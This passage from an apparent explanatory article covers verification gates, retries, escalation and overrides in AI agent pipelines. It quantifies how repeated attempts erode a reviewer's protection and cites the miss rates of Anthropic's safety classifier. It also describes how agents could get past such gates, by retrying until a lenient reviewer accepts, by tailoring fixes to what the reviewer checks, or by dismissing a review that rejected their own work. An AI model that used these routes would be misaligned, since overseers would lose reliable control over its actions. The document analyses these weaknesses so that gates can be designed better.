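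A model could also discard the rejected version and start again. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) compared this with repairing the rejected version, using two small models on 72 programming tasks and allowing one retry after a failed check. Separate final tests measured whether the answers were correct.

| Model | No retry | Fresh start | Repair |
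|---|---|---|---|
| Ornith 1.5 9B | 51.4% | 59.7% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 55.6% | 62.5% | 63.9% |

None of the differences that Rykhtik tested was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either method. The errors that the checks missed were a bigger limit. Rykhtik's figures imply that the checks passed 17 of Ornith's 35 wrong first answers and 9 of Gemma's 32. Retries could not fix those errors, because a retry happens only when a check rejects an answer.

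If the producer can't repair the work or the reviewer can't decide, the work has to be escalated to someone else. Escalation fails if nobody is responsible for the queue. tianpan.co's *approval queue nobody drains* (2026) describes an agent that correctly stopped a dangerous action and waited for a person. Nobody was watching the queue and no alarm sounded, so the customer's task sat unfinished, and the team learned of the delay only when the customer complained.

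Jarmak's requirements for an escalation would have prevented this. Each escalation should include a named owner, the evidence, the available choices, a deadline, and a statement of what stays paused and what will restart it. If the deadline passes, the system should alert another person rather than approve the work automatically, which would make the gate fail-open. The pause should be no wider than necessary. A doubtful refund should hold up any step that assumes the refund has gone through, but not other customers' orders.

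Some work should end when it fails a gate. In Zhu's economics experiment, the people at the gates refused to publish some flawed studies, which was a good result. If every refusal leads to more attempts until something passes, the gate only delays bad work. Whoever produced or commissioned the work therefore needs a way to withdraw it without being treated as having failed.

A refusal late in a task may also leave earlier steps to undo. Suppose an agent reserves stock from a supplier, books a lorry to collect it and then asks to pay, and the finance department refuses. The supplier is still holding the stock and the lorry is still coming. The agent should cancel the lorry first and then the stock, because otherwise the lorry could arrive with nothing to collect. The team therefore has to decide in advance how to reverse each step, and put a gate before any step it can't reverse.

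Undoing a software release poses a similar problem. Song recommends keeping a list of everything released together, including the prompts, tools and policies as well as the model, so that a team can restore all of it at once. The system also has to confirm what happened before it undoes or repeats anything. Wang points out that a crash can leave a record that the gate allowed an action that never took place. If the system relied on that record, it could reverse a refund the customer never received.

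### How retries weaken a gate

Suppose a reviewer passes 40% of wrong outputs, and the producer can't do the task, so every attempt is wrong. One attempt has a 40% chance of getting through. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is

1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.784,

or about 78%. With five attempts it is 92%. The reviewer still catches 60% of the wrong outputs, but a gate that allows three attempts stops this task only 22% of the time.

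Real attempts are seldom independent. If the producer repeats one error and the reviewer reacts to it the same way each time, the chance stays at 40% however often the producer tries. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each error its own chance of passing. The worst errors are the ones the producer tends to make and the reviewer almost always accepts, because repeated checks don't remove them. The chance could also exceed 78% if the producer learns from each refusal what the reviewer looks for and fixes only that.

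Retries do less harm when the producer is sometimes right. Suppose half of all attempts are correct, and the reviewer passes 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of 100 first attempts, the reviewer passes 45 correct and 20 wrong ones and rejects 35. If the producer retries the rejected tasks until everything passes, about 69 correct and 31 wrong outputs get through. Either way, 31% of the outputs that pass are wrong. Zhao and colleagues give the general rule that this share equals the chance that an attempt is both wrong and accepted, divided by the chance that it is accepted. Retries therefore finish more tasks but don't make the finished work more reliable. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes the same point about computing power, since extra attempts don't help an imperfect check tell the wrong outputs it passes from the correct ones.

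In practice, the share of passing answers that are wrong may rise after a retry, because the tasks that need one are often the hardest. In Rykhtik's experiment, 17 of the 54 first answers from Ornith that passed the checks were wrong (31%), compared with 8 of the 15 retries that passed (53%). Gemma showed no such increase (9 of 49, then 2 of 13). These numbers are too small to settle the question, but a team should measure the error rate of retries separately.

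Whenever a team changes the model, it should measure again what share of errors the reviewer passes. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often. A reviewer who passed 40% of the old model's errors might therefore pass more of the new one's, and each retry would add to the difference.

#### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of attempts. Allowing two instead of three lowers the chance in the first example from 78% to 64%. Anthropic's auto mode stops the agent and alerts the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the program if no user is present. A cap reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the dangerous actions in a test with 52 real examples. If an agent made three such attempts and the misses were independent, at least one would get through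 43% of the time. Most agents would probably try something safer after a refusal, and 52 examples give only a rough estimate, but three attempts are still a lot when one mistake could delete a database.

A new reviewer can also help, but only if the original one stays. If a second reviewer with the same 40% miss rate replaces the first, the chance that flawed work passes within three attempts remains 78%, and the producer may keep asking until it finds a lenient reviewer. Requiring both to approve every resubmission lowers the chance to 58% if their errors are independent, but only to about 68% with the correlation of 0.44 measured among AI judges.

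The third remedy is to compare each new version with the refused one. The system keeps the refused version and the reason it was refused, and shows the reviewer what has changed. A reviewer who already knows about an error is much less likely to miss it when the producer resubmits the work. For errors that a program can detect, the team can add a permanent test. Song's method does this for failures found after release, and it never removes a test just to let a new version pass.

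Checking the revised work against the listed faults shouldn't replace a full review. The producer may have introduced a new error while fixing the old one, and the reviewer may have missed others the first time.

### Overrides and their records

A gate can be wrong, and waiting for it sometimes does more harm than the error it might prevent. A change passed Meiklejohn's permit gate with a valid permit and successful tests, then made every page of a live-music app go blank during a concert. The tests had checked only the loading screen. Restoring the previous version would have fixed the app, but going through the gate would have taken about ten minutes, so Meiklejohn bypassed it and reversed three releases directly.

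Bypassing the gate was reasonable, but a planned override would have been just as fast and would have left a record. Jarmak would include in that record who was responsible, the reason, what the exception covered, the evidence available at the time and what had to happen afterwards. Like an approval, an override should apply to one version and expire. The follow-up should include the review that nobody had time for. For this kind of emergency, the team could let its software restore any recently released version without a new review, as long as nothing the old version depends on has changed.

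A team can also write an emergency exemption into the gate's settings. A sample configuration in the Kubernetes documentation has one named "breakglass", which lets requests from authorised users skip the reviewer service. The exemption covers all of those users' requests, including routine changes. A team could limit the risk by granting it for only a few hours.

Overrides are also useful when a reviewer is holding up the work. GitHub's *Dismissing reviews on Pull Requests* describes someone who asks for changes and then goes on holiday. Their review could block the work for days after the author has made the changes. A colleague can dismiss the review but has to give a reason. Dismissal could also become an easy way to silence a critic. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes a setting that limits dismissal to chosen users, teams and apps. An agent that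 writes code shouldn't be among them, because it could dismiss a review that rejected its own work.

### The cost of blocking correct work

How much a false alarm disrupts work depends on what the gate does next. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach, so a false block usually leads to one retry. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real ones, but at that rate, a session with 250 harmless actions would have about a 63% chance of at least one false block. If each block ended the session, most long sessions would fail.

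The classifier's quick first check blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. A slower second check of the blocked actions reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic says the mode suits people who would otherwise run the agent with no permission checks, and doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful human review where mistakes could do serious damage.

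False blocks can also weaken a gate in the long run, because people who keep losing time to them will look for ways around it. A fault in Meiklejohn's gate once blocked every submission, regardless of the reviewer, until someone repaired it. Each submission updated the evidence file, and the gate then rejected the submission because the file had changed.

Override records help a team find such problems before people give up on the gate. If later reviews show that most overrides let correct work through, the criterion is probably too strict or the reviewer needs better evidence. If overrides often let errors through, too many people may be able to override the gate. The team should also check whether people are bypassing a gate that has no recorded overrides, although it may simply be working well.
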